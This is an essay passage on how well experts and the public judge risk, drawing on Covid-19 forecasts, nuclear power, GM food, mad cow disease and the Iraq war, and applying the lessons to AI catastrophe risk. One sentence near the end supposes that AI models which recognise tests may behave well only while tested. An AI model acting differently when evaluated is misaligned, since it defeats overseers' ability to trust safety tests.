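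Wright and colleagues think expertise improves judgement only if experts work on familiar problems and can learn from their mistakes. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, and their probabilities are very accurate. An underwriter may wait 20 years to learn that she should have refused a policy. Her employer trains her by checking whether her judgements match those of senior colleagues, so she will pick up any bias they have. On catastrophic risk, AI researchers get even less feedback than underwriters.

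### Forecasting the Covid-19 pandemic

*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) is the best direct comparison of experts and the public. It surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 other people in Britain, nearly all between 7 and 12 April 2020. Participants made four forecasts for the end of the year and, for each, gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer.

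| Forecast | Outcome | Experts' median | Lay median | Experts whose range held the outcome | Lay people whose range held the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| Infections in the UK | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.6 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

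If people had judged their own uncertainty well, about 75% of their ranges would have contained the outcome. Both groups were overconfident, but the public was much more so. Even among the quarter of lay people who scored best on a numeracy test, only 10% to 27% of the ranges contained the outcome.

Experts and lay people both underestimated infections and deaths. Lay people's estimate of the share of infected people who would die was more than three times the actual figure, but their estimate of the number of infections was only about a twenty-fifth of the actual number. These errors partly cancelled out, so their forecast of total deaths was not much worse than the experts'.

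Combining the public's median with the experts' would have made three of the four forecasts worse than the experts' alone, because both groups were wrong in the same direction. On the British fatality rate they were wrong in opposite directions, so including the public's median could have helped, but only if it was given a weight below about 15%. An equal average would have given 25 deaths per 1,000 infections, much further from 11.8 than the experts' own figure.

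Recchia and colleagues recruited their experts through social media, and only 19 were epidemiologists. More were statisticians or mathematical modellers. The government's advisers might have done better. Some lay participants also found the instructions hard to follow. But an earlier British survey, *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found a similar pattern. In March 2020, health workers and the rest of the public both underestimated the pandemic, though health workers underestimated it by less.

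Practice at forecasting seemed to help, as well as subject knowledge. Recchia and colleagues cite evidence that practised amateur forecasters on the website Metaculus outperformed specialists in disease modelling on several questions about Covid.

### Nuclear power and genetically modified food

Almost 40% of the people in Slovic's study thought nuclear power would cause more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were a disastrous one, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, the main American assessment of the time, had concluded that the worst credible accident would quickly kill about 3,300 people, and put the odds against it in any one year at about two million to one. The figure of 3,300 left out later deaths from cancer, so the two estimates were a little closer than they seem.

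The worst accidents since then have been Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* attributes 433 deaths to Chernobyl and 2,314 to Fukushima. Nearly all the Fukushima deaths resulted from the evacuation rather than radiation. *Health Effects of Radiation*, from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, summarises a UN scientific committee's finding that no study had documented harm to local residents' health directly from radiation.

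On these figures, nuclear power has caused about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, compared with about 25 for coal. Estimates of Chernobyl's toll vary widely because nobody can identify which later cancers it caused. But even if it killed 100,000 people, nuclear power's rate would be about 1.1 deaths per terawatt-hour, less than a twentieth of coal's. If public fear led a country to replace 100 terawatt-hours a year of nuclear power with coal, it could expect around 2,500 more deaths a year.

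In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 37% of US adults said genetically modified food was generally safe to eat, compared with 88% of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Two years later, a committee of the US National Academies reviewed hundreds of studies and found no solid evidence that the modified crops on sale were less safe to eat than ordinary ones. It also compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten these foods since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where people ate very little of them, and found no difference it could attribute to the food. The committee did find that herbicide-resistant weeds were a serious farming problem. The fear of eating the crops therefore seems to have been mistaken, though people who opposed them because of the weeds were not.

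### Mad cow disease

British officials' reassurance about BSE, or mad cow disease, turned out to be wrong. British vets first identified this fatal brain disease in cattle in 1986. An expert committee advised in 1989 that it was most unlikely to affect people, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if this was wrong. Ministers repeated the reassurance more prominently than the warning. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably caused a new and fatal human disease, variant CJD.

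There is less evidence about what the public believed before 1996. Wright and colleagues say that politicians used expert predictions selectively to reassure a frightened public. In 1990, beef sales fell and some schools stopped serving beef. But most people kept eating it, so either the reassurance worked or they thought the risk was small enough to accept. The public was evidently less sure than ministers that beef was safe, but nobody can show that its estimate of the danger was accurate.

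Variant CJD has killed 178 people in Britain, about one in 320,000 of the roughly 57 million who lived there at the time. Officials were wrong to call beef safe, but they would have been right to say in 1990 that each person's risk was very small. Alarm also went too far after 1996, when some scientists feared tens of thousands of deaths or more. The toll might have been higher without a 1989 ban on using the most infectious parts of cattle in human food.

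The official inquiry into BSE concluded in 2000 that the government had not lied. Ministers believed the risk was remote and played down what scientists did not know because they were anxious to prevent an overreaction. A more sceptical public with real influence might have forced ministers to publish the experts' warning along with the reassurance, whether or not the public's own estimate of the risk was accurate.

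### The Iraq war

Before the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, US leaders said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. US intelligence agencies broadly agreed, with some dissent about the nuclear programme. Most of the public believed these claims too, and a Gallup poll just after the invasion found 72% in favour of the war. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, which the United States and its allies had sent to look for the weapons, reported that Iraq had no stockpiles.

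The public could not inspect Iraqi factories or read secret reports, so people largely took their beliefs about Iraqi weapons from their leaders. But leaders did not create all the support for war. Gallup found 52% in favour of using troops to remove Saddam Hussein in February 2001, before the attacks of 11 September and before the government began making its case for an invasion.

The public also wrongly suspected Saddam Hussein of involvement in the September 11 attacks, a mistake the intelligence agencies had not made. In a Washington Post poll in August 2003, 69% of Americans thought it at least likely that he had been personally involved. Officials had often mentioned him and the attacks together, and many people apparently inferred a connection.

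In early 2003, about nine in ten people in Spain opposed the Iraq war, which their government supported. A public veto in each country would have kept Spain out of the war but not the United States. This doesn't show that Spaniards judged the evidence about weapons better, since many opposed the war on principle or because the United Nations had not approved it, and would have opposed it even if the weapons had existed.

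### Independent and copied errors

In these cases, the public's errors were related to those of elites in different ways. On nuclear power and genetically modified food, specialists were roughly right and the public was independently wrong, so giving any weight to the public's estimates would have added error. On BSE, officials leaned towards reassurance and at least part of the public leaned towards alarm, so each could have corrected the other. Americans got their mistaken belief in Iraqi weapons of mass destruction from their leaders, so it could not have corrected the leaders' error. Both groups' Covid forecasts in April 2020 were also wrong in the same direction, but neither group need have copied the other, because both were working from the same few weeks of data.

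The public and experts both underestimated AI's abilities, as they had underestimated Covid, and the public was further off each time. The pattern is less clear for the danger of AI. Most nuclear engineers and plant scientists thought the public's fears were exaggerated, but many AI researchers share the public's concern. If that concern is mistaken, the public may have picked up the mistake from specialists.

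### Selection, hindsight and technologies without a record

Four cases cannot show how often the public is right, and critics and defenders of the public could each easily choose four that support their view. Asbestos and leaded petrol would add examples of officials and companies that were slow to accept a danger, while fears about vaccines and power lines would add false alarms. Writers also tend to remember cases in which somebody was badly wrong and forget the many in which the public and experts agreed and were right. A fair test would list new technologies in advance, record what both groups expected from each, and later compare those expectations with what happened.

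Hindsight makes mistakes look more obvious than they were. The experts who called human infection from BSE unlikely in 1989 may have made a reasonable estimate from the evidence they had, since unlikely things sometimes happen. A fear can likewise be reasonable even if the disaster never comes. Our World in Data's figures for nuclear power cover the 57 years from 1965 to 2021. If the chance of an accident that killed 100,000 people had been 5% every year, the chance of avoiding one throughout that period would have been only about 5%. With a 1% annual chance, it would have been 56%. The record is therefore strong evidence against an annual risk of 5% but hardly any evidence against one of 1%. Safety rules that public fear encouraged may also have kept the toll down.

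Specialists' reassurance is less valuable for advanced AI than it was for nuclear power or genetically modified crops. Nuclear engineers could test components and calculate how a reactor would behave, and plant scientists could feed a new crop to animals before people ate it. AI developers can test their systems too, but as models get better at recognising tests, good behaviour during a test becomes weaker evidence that they are safe.

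BSE in about 1989 is a closer parallel to AI. Scientists did not understand what caused the disease, any harm to people would take years to appear, and the ministry that protected consumers was also responsible for the success of farming. Iraq is relevant because the public has to rely on AI companies' claims about unreleased systems, as Americans relied on their government's claims about Iraq's weapons. None of these parallels shows how likely AI is to cause a disaster.

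### Fear as a mistake or as a value

Lawyers and psychologists have drawn opposite lessons from this record. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wants to protect policy from the public's errors. In *The Laws of Fear* (2001), he concluded from Slovic's work and other research that people make many mistakes about risk. In a 2005 book with almost the same title, he proposed giving more authority over risk to experts who would be hard for politicians to pressure and would compare the costs and benefits of each rule.

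Slovic himself disagreed. In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), a reply to Sunstein written with the legal scholar Dan Kahan and two colleagues, he argued that people form beliefs about danger that fit their picture of a good society, a tendency the paper calls cultural cognition. Someone who distrusts big business may see nuclear power as dangerous, while someone who admires industry may see it as safe. On this view, disputes about risk often divide the public, with experts on both sides, and a cost-benefit analysis that counts only deaths and money discards the public's values along with its errors. Slovic and his colleagues conceded that this might be the best argument for Sunstein's plan, since leaving those values out would keep bitter cultural conflicts out of the law.

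In his answer, *Misfearing* (2006), Sunstein argued that cultural cognition is a product of the limits of human reasoning. People adopt the beliefs of those around them, and this leads them to fear small dangers and neglect large ones. He accepted that officials should respect people's values, but did not think it undemocratic to ignore their factual mistakes.

In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), Kahan reports that over ten years of studies, the people most inclined to reason carefully were the most divided about climate change, fracking and carrying concealed handguns. This counts against Sunstein's explanation. It is also a problem for his remedy, because experts have cultural loyalties too. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic found in *Intuitive toxicology* (1992) that toxicologists' views of chemical risks differed depending on whether they worked for industry, universities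 or government. But Kahan's findings do not make the public's beliefs any more accurate.

The two sides can both be right, because the same fear can reflect both values and factual errors. Suppose mountain climbing kills 100 people a year, all of whom chose to climb, and a chemical plant kills 50 people a year who had no choice. A citizen who thinks an involuntary death is three times as bad will want to restrict the plant first. She has made no factual mistake, and an official who counts only deaths would overrule her values. But if she wants to close the plant because she believes it kills 5,000 people a year, she has made the kind of factual error Sunstein wants to keep out of policy. In Slovic's data, both dread and people's estimates of deaths helped predict how risky they thought a technology was, so the public's fear of nuclear power probably reflected both.

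Sunstein's proposal works best where experts can show that their estimates are good, as they largely can for coal and nuclear power but not for an AI catastrophe.
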